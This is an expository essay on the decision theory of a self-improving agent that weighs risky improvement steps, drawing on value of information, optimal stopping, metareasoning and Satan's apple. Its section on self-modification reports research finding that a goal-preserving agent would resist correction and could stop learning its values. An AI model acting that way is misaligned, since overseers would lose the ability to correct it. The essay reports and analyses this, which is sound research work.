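The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds the increase from each payoff to the next higher one, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least the higher payoff. Lottery 1 is worth 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)², or about 0.28. Lottery 2 is worth −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14. The agent therefore chooses lottery 1.

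Suppose the agent can find out whether event 3 has happened before choosing. If event 3 has happened, both lotteries pay 0. If not, lottery 1 is now worth about 1.11 and lottery 2 about 1.22, so the agent switches to lottery 2. Finding out first therefore has the same payoffs as choosing lottery 2 from the start. Before learning anything, the agent values lottery 2 at half as much as lottery 1, so it prefers not to find out.

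Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence in such a case might still be irrational from the standpoint of forming beliefs. According to Ahmed and Salow, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that someone who accepts this kind of risk-avoidance as rational can't hold that view. Evidence that doesn't settle a question may move a belief further from the truth, and a risk-averse agent might reasonably refuse to take that chance.

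On the ladder, however, such risk aversion strengthens the case for the test. Under the same squaring rule, an untested step from rung 2 is worth about 169.2, stopping is worth 175, and pausing to test is worth about 181.3. Imprecise beliefs about the next step's risk needn't count against the test either, because a perfect test reveals whether the step is safe, whereas learning which urn it is still leaves the marble's colour uncertain.

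### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow conclude that learning more before acting isn't always advisable. But they recommend that an agent make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Suppose the agent can bet on heads or tails and can make its bet depend on whether it will rain tomorrow. It has four plans: heads either way, tails either way, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse. The first two plans are the original bets, so the best of the four is at least as good as the better of those bets. The argument assumes only that the agent can rank its options consistently, not that it ranks them by expected utility.

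The agent needn't learn the answer itself, because it could program a computer to place whichever bet the plan specifies. Learning and then choosing has the same effect only if the observation fully answers a definite question and the agent then does what the best plan would have done. The unmarked clock doesn't answer a definite question, and the agent with the two lotteries switches away from its best plan. Ye defends the related principle that more evidence is always preferable if the agent is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before the evidence came in. Resolute agents do follow their earlier plans, but a separate defence is needed for choosing that way.

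The best plan for the ladder's agent is to climb after a pass and stay after a fail. If it could commit to that rule before the test, the test would be useful even if its successor would have chosen differently. If the successor will make its own decision, the value of the test depends on what kind of agent the successor is.

### Whether to trust the later self

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which takes the trust in one's later self that Skyrms's version of the theorem relies on and makes it a requirement of rationality. If P₀ is the agent's present probability and P₁ its later one, then for any claim A

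P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

If an agent is sure that tomorrow it will be 90% confident that the next step is safe, it should be 90% confident today.

The principle is too strong as a requirement on every agent. David Christensen gave the example of someone who knows that a drug will soon make them confident they can fly, but who shouldn't be confident of it now. William Talbott pointed out that ordinary forgetting is also a counterexample. You may be certain what you ate tonight and know that you will be much less sure in a year, but that gives you no reason to doubt it today. A natural fix is to apply the principle only where the agent expects to gain true information, update on it correctly and forget nothing.

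An agent that expects its judgement to be impaired should treat its later opinion as a fact to plan around. Bradley and Steele describe Ulysses this way, as playing a kind of game against his future self, whose moves he can predict but not control.

On the ladder, the test is worth running even if the agent has considerable doubts about its successor. The successor might be so eager that it would climb even after a failed test, in which case the pause would lose 5 and gain nothing. Pausing would still be better than taking an untested step as long as the chance of this was below about 43%. If the successor might instead misread the result and climb only when the step is unsafe, the limit is about 18%. An agent with graver doubts should also reconsider the two improvement steps that would produce such a successor.

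### Whether the agent keeps its goals

A successor could reason perfectly and still drop the pause because it has different goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent will try to prevent such a change in goals, because its current goals are more likely to be achieved if its successors share them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tests this argument in a formal model. At each time step, the agent chooses an act and can also replace its utility function or its policy, the rule it will use to choose later acts. Whether the agent keeps pursuing its original goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

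| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or modified | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Sees no difference between modifying and not, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The modified one | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

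Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug in its interface. The bug would let it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and no longer needs to win, but a realistic agent leaves it alone because it foresees that it would then play worse, which is bad according to its current goal.

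A realistic agent values an act a that installs a new policy π′ as

Q(a) = E[u + γV(π′)]

Here u is the utility of what follows immediately, V(π′) is the value of letting the new policy make all later choices, and γ is a discount factor between zero and one. The agent calculates both u and V(π′) with its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first agent chooses optimally by this measure, every successor it actually produces will too. They prove this one step at a time, showing that if a successor would choose badly after some observation the agent thinks possible, creating it has a lower value than keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent doesn't create it.

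The designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, and the agent can still make useful changes such as running faster. But the agent would also keep whatever goal it starts with. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a badly specified goal would resist correction, and that one built to learn its values might modify itself to stop learning. Their model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, whereas the agent on the ladder pauses because it doesn't know.

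Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption that the agent always chooses optimally. Their agent may fall short of the best available value by up to ε, measured at the start. At time t, the loss in value from then on can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could ever obtain from any point on. The reason is that the agent discounts a loss at time t by γᵗ⁻¹ when it makes its first choice, so a large loss far enough in the future looks like a small error now. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at first, about 1 by time 23, and the entire achievable value of 10 by time 45.

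Imperfect knowledge doesn't compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment, or too low a discount factor. Such an agent can lose a great deal, but self-modification doesn't increase the largest loss it can suffer. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 when γ is 0.9, however often it modifies itself. Because it optimises the wrong goal perfectly, it ensures that its successors keep exactly that goal.

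These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate this far. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody steps in to correct it. Someone who cares only about discounted value measured from the start loses no more than ε. The growing loss matters to anyone who cares about later periods for their own sake and discounts only to make the problem easier to compute.

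The ladder has no discounting, but the risk of losing everything has a similar effect, since what happens at rung 2 matters only if the agent gets there. Skipping the pause loses 3.75 when valued at rung 2, but about 3.4 when valued at rung 0, which is 2% of the climb's value. An agent that accepts any choice within 3% of the best could therefore build a successor that refuses the pause. This could happen even if both agents had the same goal and neither was impatient.

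### Exceptions or hidden costs?

A defender of the theorem can reply that none of these cases is an exception, because in each, learning has a cost that the description leaves out. Wheeler discusses this view, and Bradley and Steele adopt it for spoilers. They point out that if a friend offers to tell you how the novel you're reading ends, the information isn't free, because knowing the ending changes the utility of reading on.

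The reply works well for the novel, where the reader can take the lost suspense into account before she learns anything, and for the joint project, where the cost is the lost agreement. It is less convincing for the clock and the urns, where the supposed cost is that the agent will later choose badly by its present standards. If that counts as a cost, so does any other harm from learning, and the theorem is safe only by definition. Ye counts money, time and opportunity as costs, but rejects a definition so broad that it would make the principle trivial.

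The agent should do the same thing under either wording, since it compares the same totals. But talking about hidden costs is useful in practice because the agent can't call a test or an improvement step harmless until it has considered how its successor will use what it learns. It has to consider this before the step, because a successor that no longer values caution won't regard skipping the test as a loss.

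## When is one more improvement always better than stopping?

On the original ladder, another improvement isn't always better than stopping, but with larger gains or smaller risks, the agent might find it better at every rung it reached. The theory of optimal stopping gives exact conditions for this and also shows how such an agent can end up with nothing. Most of what follows assumes that the agent has no test and that stopping is permanent.

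### Where to stop on the ladder

The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes a stopping problem as a series of observations with known probabilities, a reward for stopping after each one, and a reward for never stopping. The agent makes the observations one at a time, and after each it either takes the reward or continues. A stopping rule specifies which to do after every possible history of observations. On the ladder, each observation is whether the latest step succeeded, and the reward for never stopping is zero because the agent collects only when it stops.

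Abraham Wald studied problems of this kind in the 1940s, when he asked how long a statistician should keep sampling before drawing a conclusion. In 1952 J. L. Snell generalised them to stopping problems outside statistics.

If the ladder has a top, the agent can find the best rule by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Suppose the top is rung 5. An agent there can only stop, and gets 196.875. An agent on rung 4 can therefore compare getting 193.75 by stopping with a 95% chance of getting 196.875 by continuing. The same reasoning applies to each lower rung in turn.

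| Rung | Stop | Go on, then choose well | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 196.9 | – | Stop |
| 4 | 193.8 | 187.0 | Stop |
| 3 | 187.5 | 184.1 | Stop |
| 2 | 175 | 178.1 | Go on |
| 1 | 150 | 169.2 | Go on |
| 0 | 100 | 160.8 | Go on |

Each figure for going on is 95% of the better figure in the row above. The agent should climb to rung 3 and stop there. Kifer, in *An Introduction to Financial Mathematics*, gives the general equation, in which Yₙ is the reward for stopping at stage n and Vₙ is the value of being there and choosing well:

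Vₙ = max(Yₙ, E[Vₙ₊₁])

The ladder has no top, though, so there is no last decision to start from. One-step look-ahead is a simpler rule that doesn't need one. An agent that follows it stops as soon as stopping now is at least as good as taking exactly one more step and then stopping. Let v be the value of the current rung, g the proportional gain from the next step, and p the risk of losing everything. The agent goes on if

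(1 − p)(1 + g)v > v

which simplifies to

p < g/(1 + g)

The first step on the ladder raises the agent's value by half, so g is 0.5 and the step is worth taking at any risk below 33%. The thresholds for the next three steps are 14.3%, 6.7% and 3.2%. At a risk of 5%, the agent takes three steps and stops at rung 3, which is also the stopping point found by backward induction.

In general, the threshold at rung n is 1/(2ⁿ⁺² − 1), which roughly halves with each step, so any constant risk eventually exceeds it. The agent would stop at rung 2 if the risk were 10%, at rung 4 if it were 2%, and at rung 18 if it were one in a million.

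Testing raises the point at which the agent should stop. If the agent could also run its perfect test at rung 3, again reducing its payoff by 5, then pausing to test and climbing only if the step was safe would be worth about 188.4, slightly more than the 187.5 it gets by stopping. So an agent that wants to climb as high as is sensible has a reason to pause.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

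An agent using one-step look-ahead ignores everything beyond the next rung, but the rule still gives the right answer here because the ladder is a monotone stopping problem. Chow and Robbins (1961) identified this class of problems in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications* and showed that one-step look-ahead gives the right answer in them. A stopping problem is monotone if, once look-ahead favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. The ladder meets this condition because the risk stays at 5% while the threshold falls.

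The proof for a monotone problem with a last stage uses backward induction. If look-ahead favours stopping now, it will also favour stopping one stage before the end, so an agent there gains nothing by going on. If an agent two stages before the end went on, it would therefore stop after one step, and look-ahead favours stopping immediately over that. The same argument works back to the present. For a problem without a last stage, the textbook's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* also requires that cutting the problem off at a distant stage loses almost nothing. The ladder meets this requirement because no rung is worth more than 200 and the agent is very unlikely to get far at a 5% risk per step.

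The ladder's closest relative in that chapter is the burglar problem. A burglar keeps what he steals until he is caught, when he loses all of it. If an average burglary brings in μ and he gets away with probability β, he should retire once he has

βμ/(1 − β)

With average takings of 10 and a 5% chance of being caught, the burglar retires once he has 190. His average takings stay the same, unlike the ladder's shrinking gains, but he has more to lose each time he goes out. Likewise, if every rung of the ladder added 50, an agent facing a 5% risk would stop on reaching 950. For another step to always be worth taking at a constant risk, the gains have to grow in proportion to what the agent already has.

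When look-ahead favours going on, the agent can rely on that result as long as a best rule exists, because at least one plan that goes on is better than stopping. A result in favour of stopping is less reliable if the problem isn't monotone. Suppose rung 5 is a breakthrough worth 250. From rung 3, one more step is still worth only 184.1, so look-ahead favours stopping at 187.5. Two more steps are worth 0.9025 × 250, or about 225.6, but an agent that judged improvements one at a time would stop before reaching the breakthrough.

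A house seller can make the same mistake. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each costs 0.02 to obtain, and the seller can't go back to an earlier one. The average offer is 0.5, so a seller looking one step ahead accepts anything above 0.48, which brings in about 0.70 on average after costs. The textbook's chapter *Applications* shows that it is best to wait for an offer of at least 1 − √(2 × 0.02), or 0.8, which brings in an average of 0.8 after costs. If the seller can go back to earlier offers, the problem becomes monotone and look-ahead gives the right rule. An agent that tries new designs one after another is in a similar position, and look-ahead suits it better if it can restore an earlier design.

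### Two ways to have no best stopping point

Some stopping problems have no best rule at all. Two conditions together guarantee that there is one:

1. E[sup Yₙ] is finite. Here sup Yₙ is the highest reward that ever comes up, which someone who could see the whole future would wait for. The average of this over all possible futures has to be finite.
2. Y∞ ≥ lim sup Yₙ. The reward for never stopping, Y∞, has to be at least the limit superior of the rewards for stopping. This is the highest level that the rewards keep coming close to, however long the agent goes on.

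The ladder satisfies both at a 5% risk. The highest reward is at most 200. An agent that never stops will eventually fail, and it earns no reward either by stopping after the failure or by never stopping.

Without the risk, the agent is certain to reach any rung it chooses, and each rung is worth more than the one before, so another step is always better. But the rewards for stopping approach 200 while never stopping is still worth 0, which breaks the second condition. An agent that keeps climbing because the next rung is always better never stops, so it gets nothing. The philosopher John Pollock described the same predicament with a wine that improves for as long as it stays in the bottle. On any given day, its immortal owner does better by waiting, but an owner who always waits never drinks it. Satan's apple and the procrastination paradox, which come up later, share this structure.

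This predicament does little harm to an agent that will settle for slightly less than the best. At rung 10 it has 199.9 and can gain less than 0.1 by going on. Chow and Robbins include a general result of Snell's, which implies that if the rewards never exceed some quantity with a finite average, then for any chosen margin there is a rule that comes within that margin of the best achievable value. A small penalty for delay also helps. If each step reduced the reward by 0.1, the agent should stop at rung 9, because the step to rung 10 gains slightly less than that.

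Breaking the first condition has worse consequences. Suppose an agent starts with a utility of 1 and can repeatedly take a gamble that either triples its utility or reduces it to zero, with equal odds. Each gamble multiplies its expected utility by 1.5, so taking another is always better than stopping. A plan to stop after ten wins has an expected utility of about 57.7, but the agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. If it never stops, it will lose everything with probability one.

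The second condition holds here, since the gambler eventually has nothing and never stopping also pays nothing. To see that the first fails, note that the chance of exactly k wins before the first loss is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, and the highest reward in that case is 3ᵏ. The average is therefore

½(1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + …)

which is infinite. Unlike on the ladder without risk, the agent can't settle for a rule that is nearly the best, because for any rule with a finite value there is another worth more than twice as much. *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, which also covers later chapters of the textbook, separates the conditions with a similar pair of examples. One breaks only the first and the other only the second, and an agent using look-ahead gets nothing in either.

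Less extreme gambles have the same problem. If each improvement step raises an agent's value by 10% but carries a 5% risk of losing everything, it multiplies expected utility by 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045. An agent that starts at 100 and plans to take 100 such steps has an expected utility of about 8,160 and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. The first condition fails whenever the risk and proportional gain are constant and every step is worth taking.

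One response is that utility must have an upper limit. If that limit is 1,000, the gambler stops after six wins, when it has 729, because even odds of 1,000 or nothing are worth only 500. A best rule now exists, but a gambler who follows it still loses everything 63 times out of 64. Discounting doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the gambler multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each round of delay, each gamble still multiplies its expected discounted reward by 1.35. Hordijk and Tijms (1972) show that even with discounting, there may be no best rule if costs have no limit.

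When the first condition fails, expected utility can be undefined. In the house-selling problem, this happens if very high offers are common enough that the average of the squared offer is infinite. Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, prove that some stopping rules then have infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so the difference between them is undefined. They instead compare rules by their average result over many independent repetitions. By that standard, the usual rule of waiting for a high enough offer is still best.

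They also construct a rule that looks better than it is. The seller is certain to stop eventually, and its expected payoff is large and positive at any late stage where it stops. Multiplying each of these expected payoffs by the probability of stopping at that stage and adding the results gives an infinite total. Yet over many repetitions, the rule's average payoff falls without limit. An agent could make the same mistake by adding up the expected contributions of separate improvement steps, each of which looks favourable.

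Unlimited stakes can also make an agent stop when it should go on. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example that can be described as a debt. An agent owes 0.9 and can pay now or wait. Each time it waits, a fair coin either cancels the debt or raises it, first to 1.9, then to 3.9, 7.9 and so on. Waiting once and then paying has an expected cost of 0.95, so an agent using look-ahead pays at once. But an agent with unlimited credit can wait until the coin cancels the debt, which is certain to happen eventually, and pay nothing. Look-ahead fails even though the problem is monotone, because any deadline, however distant, changes the answer.

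### When never stopping is best

Suppose that at every rung the next step's risk is below g/(1 + g), so one more step is always better than stopping. If the two conditions both hold, a best rule exists. That rule can't stop at any rung, because a further step would be better, so the best rule is never to stop. If either condition fails, never stopping may not be better than stopping, even though one more step is better at every rung.

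(A step needn't be worth taking on its own. It is enough that from every rung, some higher rung is worth more than the current one after allowing for all the risks on the way, as with the breakthrough at rung 5.)

The paradox on the ladder without risk arose from assuming that the agent collects nothing until it stops. That assumption fits a wine, which gives no benefit until someone drinks it, but many agents benefit from their abilities as they improve. Suppose the agent instead receives the first 100 at the start and each later gain as soon as it makes it. Never stopping then gives a total of 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or 200, which is the level that the rewards for stopping approach. Both conditions hold, and the paradox disappears because never stopping is the best choice.

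When each step carries some risk, whether to continue depends on what a failure destroys. If the agent keeps all its gains and a failure only prevents further improvement, it has nothing to lose by trying another step. Never stopping is then best at any risk below 100%, and at a 5% risk it is worth about 190.5.

That assumption is generous, since a failed improvement could also destroy what the agent would have earned by staying as it was. Suppose the agent earns a tenth of its rung's value each period and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per period, so that staying on a rung forever is worth exactly what the ladder says. It can take a step after each period, and a failure ends all its later income. Taking one more step and then staying put is better than staying put now if

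0.1v + 0.9(1 − p)(1 + g)v > v

This simplifies to the same test as before, p < g/(1 + g). With no risk, the agent should keep improving forever, but at a 5% risk it should still stop at rung 3.

| What the agent receives | What a failed step destroys | Best policy with no risk | Best policy at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rung's value, on stopping | Everything | None exists | Stop at rung 3 |
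| Each gain as it is made | Only further gains | Never stop | Never stop |
| Income each period | All later income | Never stop | Stop at rung 3 |

An agent can therefore answer the objection about the wine by pointing to the benefits it collects along the way. But it still hasn't shown that it should accept the next risk, because that depends on how much of its future a failure would destroy.

Patience might seem to favour stopping early, but usually it does the reverse. Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*, consider an agent that receives income until it stops and then a final payment. If the final payment can't be negative, a more patient agent never stops sooner than a less patient one. (They also compare agents whose patience changes over time, a matter for the next section but one.)

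The result can reverse if stopping means taking on a burden. Their example is a chore that gets worse the longer it is put off. If the chore grows by 5% a year, someone who discounts the future at 3% does it at once, while someone who discounts at 8% puts it off as long as possible. A flaw that becomes harder to repair as the agent grows more complex would be this kind of chore, so a patient agent would stop early to repair it.

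### What it takes to survive

An agent with a constant risk per step can't expect to survive indefinitely. At 5%, its chance of surviving falls below one half after 14 steps and below 1% after 90. Lower risks at later steps help only if they fall fast enough. If pₙ is the risk of step n and the steps fail independently, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* uses the fact that, as long as no single risk is 100%, this product is positive if and only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Because 1 − p ≤ e⁻ᵖ, the chance of surviving is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then from some step onwards the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of those remaining steps fails is no more than the sum of their risks, so an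 agent that gets that far has at least an even chance of surviving all the rest.

Even if the risk from each improvement approaches zero, the agent's chance of surviving forever can be zero. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving 99 improvements is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 99/100, or 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the first risk is 5% and each later one is half the one before, the risks add up to 10% and the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving forever.

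These risks, which halve with each step, are low enough to make every improvement worth taking. If the agent is paid only when it stops, it still has no best point to stop. Its expected payoff, measured from the start, approaches about 180.7 as it plans to stop later, but never reaches it. If the agent earns income along the way, it should never stop improving.

How safe an agent is when it takes only worthwhile steps depends on how much it can gain. Such steps never lower its expected utility, so if it starts on a rung worth v₀ and could reach one worth vₙ, its chance of surviving that far must be at least v₀/vₙ. No rung of the ladder is worth more than twice the first, so this chance is always at least 50%. When the possible gains have no limit, this guarantee disappears, and an agent can be certain to destroy itself through a series of steps that each raise its expected utility.

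If an agent values survival for its own sake, its utilities should already reflect this. The agent therefore can't justify a step by its gain in ability alone, and must also count everything it would lose if the step failed. Placing a higher value on survival makes g smaller, because it adds the same amount to the utility of the current rung and the next.

### Thinking as a costly step

An agent can also always deliberate for one more step. Since at least 1968, researchers in artificial intelligence have asked when a program should stop thinking and act. That year, I. J. Good and J. E. Matheson separately proposed choosing computations by how much they were likely to improve the resulting decision. Russell and Wefald developed this idea into a theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, in works including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

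The value of a computation can be defined as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states that the standard version of this theory assumes computations have no external effects. They change what the agent believes, and their only direct effect on its reward is the penalty.

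*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) uses this assumption to put an upper limit on how long an agent should expect to think. Suppose each computation lowers the agent's utility by c, and the agent does N computations before choosing. Let M be the expected utility of the option that looks best at the start, and let M* be the average utility the agent would get if it could learn everything relevant before choosing. M* − M is the value of perfect information.

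The bound follows from two comparisons. An agent that thinks for the best length of time must do at least as well as one that chooses immediately, so the expected utility of its eventual choice, minus c × E[N], is at least M. But no amount of thinking can be better than learning everything, so the expected utility of that choice is at most M*. Together these give

c × E[N] ≤ M* − M

The agent's expected loss from thinking can't exceed the value of perfect information. At rung 2 of the ladder, perfect information about the next step is worth 8.75. If the pause consisted of many small tests that each lowered the agent's payoff by 0.5, it should expect to run at most 17.5 of them.

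The bound applies to the average and doesn't always set a deadline. Hay and colleagues give an example in which one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal odds. If simulating the uncertain option uses up little enough utility, the agent should continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. A pair of simulations with one success and one failure leaves the agent where it began, and has a probability of 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. Ten such pairs in a row have a probability of only about 0.03%, but no fixed number of simulations is always enough. Other cases do have a firm limit. If the uncertain option's success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and the other option's rate is known, the agent should never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost per simulation. When c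 is 0.01, the limit is 22.

One-step look-ahead is often a poor guide to thinking, because changing the agent's mind may take more than one computation. This could end a pause too soon, as in the earlier example of a single improvement with an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 300. Running the weaker test once, which passes 60% of sound changes and 50% of harmful ones, is worth nothing. But improving after two independent fails would contribute 12.8 − 15, or −2.2, to the expected value, so the agent should hold in that case. Two tests are therefore worth 2.2 together. If each test reduced the payoff by 0.5, an agent that considered them one at a time would skip both.

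Hay and colleagues found a similar weakness in an experiment with 25 options. The one-step policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A policy that considered several simulations of the same option did much better. They also tested a Go program that estimated the value of simulations at the first move of each search to decide which to run and when to stop. It won up to 64% of games against a program that used a standard method.

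The bound assumes that M* is a fixed ceiling. Thinking leaves M* fixed because it helps the agent choose among options without making any of them better, but self-improvement may raise it. Suppose that each improvement step reduces the agent's payoff by 2 and, besides informing its choice, makes every option worth 3 more. However many steps the agent has already taken, it gains at least 1 by taking another before it chooses. The value of perfect information at the start therefore no longer gives a bound, and if the agent gets nothing until it chooses, it is again in the same position as the wine's owner.

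A limit returns if improvement can raise the attainable payoff by no more than some total amount R. The same two comparisons then give

c × E[N] ≤ M* − M + R

This bound may be very loose. On the ladder without risk, there is nothing to learn and R is 100, so at a cost of 0.1 per step the bound allows 1,000 steps, but the agent should take only nine. The agent must also know R in advance to calculate the bound, and an agent that keeps discovering new ways to improve may not know it.

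Thinking and improving aren't always easy to separate. Many Go programs keep their simulation results and reuse them on later moves, so a simulation can also improve choices the program hasn't reached yet. Hay and colleagues note that counting this future value would require a substantial extension of the theory, and they use an approximation. A self-improving agent that develops a better way of reasoning during a pause faces the same problem on a larger scale. What it learns may help it decide whether the next step is safe, but it has also changed itself, so the limit on how long it should think no longer applies in its original form.

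## Can every step be reasonable and the whole sequence a disaster?

On the ladder without risk, every further step is an improvement, yet an agent that takes them all ends up with nothing. Such an agent may be failing to think ahead. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives this explanation for the fate of a man in Purgatory who can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each time he has served his day, God offers him the same deal again before he can collect. He accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. The paper also describes a case in which asking that question doesn't help.

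### Satan's apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. In the version in *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), the first slice is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. She can take any finite number of slices without penalty. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10.

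Eve does better by taking any given slice, whatever she does with the others. If she takes infinitely many of the others, God will expel her anyway, so she might as well have this one too. If she takes only finitely many, one more keeps the number finite, and she still won't be expelled. Decision theorists say that taking the slice dominates refusing it. Since this is true of every slice, she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10, or −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

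If Eve has to choose all her slices at once, the reasoning contains a fallacy. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, in which one pair of trousers goes best with everything. Some outfit must be the best, and it must include those trousers, because otherwise swapping them in would improve it. But Eve has no best selection, since she can improve any finite selection by adding a slice, so she can't infer that she should take every dominant slice. She should take a large finite number, and ten slices already give her 0.999.

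When she decides about one slice at a time, the answer depends on whether she expects each choice to influence later ones. Suppose she thinks taking slice n would raise her probability of taking infinitely many slices by q. She gains 1/2ⁿ from the slice and loses 10q, so she should refuse it if q is greater than 1/(10 × 2ⁿ). For the tenth slice, this is about 1 in 10,000, so even a slight tendency to form a habit would be a reason to refuse. But if she is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every slice, even though she can foresee the result. Planning to stop after a million slices wouldn't help, because when Satan offered the next one, taking it would again be better.

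To make this conclusion easier to accept, they hand Eve's decisions to infinitely many advisers who all want what is best for her. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one slice. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking slice 37, and the others should recommend taking theirs. No adviser makes a mistake, but God still expels Eve. The successors of a self-improving agent could be in a similar position if each decided only about its own step and treated the rest as settled.

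Eve can escape if she can bind herself at the start to taking only, say, the first million slices. But the commitment has to be extremely reliable. If each later refusal had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing, she would take infinitely many slices with probability one.

### Is Eve irrational?

Arntzenius and colleagues think that Eve can be perfectly rational and suffers only because she can't bind herself. They see nothing left to criticise if each decision is rational, because people make decisions one at a time. They reject separate rules of rationality for whole sequences because such rules would give nobody a reason to choose differently at any particular moment. Ulysses needed to be tied to the mast because he expected the song to distort his values, but Eve would benefit from binding herself even though her values never change.

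They do expect an agent to use whatever control it has. In a related case, a man wins a large prize if he says "one" infinitely often, and no single answer makes any difference. If he could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start, they consider it irrational not to have done so.

Meacham objects to the principle behind this defence, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. Letting Eve bind herself gives her more options, which makes it a different problem. Doing well in that problem wouldn't show that the theory advises her well in the original one. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding, but some theories can avoid Eve's.

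His example is cohesive decision theory. The agent compares complete strategies using the probabilities and utilities it had at the beginning, then follows the best one at each point. When no strategy is best, as with the apple, Meacham allows any that comes close enough. Eve may then take the first 100 slices and stop, although nothing forces her to. An agent on the ladder that chose this way would pause at rung 2 even if the pause had come to feel like a loss of 10, because at rung 0 the plan with the pause was worth more. Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities. That version also keeps Eve in Eden, but the agent on the ladder could still skip the pause if its feelings about it changed.

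If Arntzenius and colleagues are right, an agent needs some device that controls its later choices to keep a planned pause, but on Meacham's view a different way of choosing may be enough.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, attribute the problem to what they call discontinuity at infinity. As Eve takes more slices, her selection approaches the whole apple and its value approaches 1, but the whole apple is worth −9. The ladder without risk has the same kind of gap, between 200 and 0.

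They also connect the case to money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent where it started but with less money, even though the agent prefers to make each trade. Philosophers use money pumps to show that certain preferences are irrational, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses them to defend each axiom of expected utility theory. But Eve is vulnerable to a money pump even though her preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues consider whether binding solves this problem, or whether the problem disappears once Eve revises her beliefs about what she will do as she deliberates. They conclude that if no solution works, money-pump arguments are invalid.

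Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends causal decision theory against two arguments of this type. One possible defence is that Eve could have done better whatever she does, so any strategy can be criticised for leaving her avoidably worse off. That is true, but she misses out on 0.001 if she stops after ten slices and loses 10 if she takes them all. A theory that doesn't distinguish between these outcomes isn't much use to an agent deciding when to stop.

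No real agent will receive infinitely many offers in two minutes, but a self-improving agent may, like Eve, have no known last step. Without one, it can't use backward induction to discover that a series of attractive choices will end badly.

### Disasters with a last step

Warren Quinn described a finite case in 1990, known as the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may raise it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to go up and take the money. At setting 1,000 he is in agony and would gladly return his $10 million to be back at 0.

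The self-torturer case requires preferences that aren't transitive. If someone with transitive preferences prefers B to A and C to B, they also prefer C to A. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. An agent that gives every outcome a utility can't have these preferences, because if each outcome in a finite series has a higher utility than the one before, the last has a higher utility than the first. This is why Eve, who does give every outcome a utility, meets disaster only with infinitely many slices, and why the ladder's agent can't be a self-torturer. An agent that takes 100 favourable gambles and almost certainly ends with nothing isn't an exception, because it values the 100 gambles together more than what it started with.

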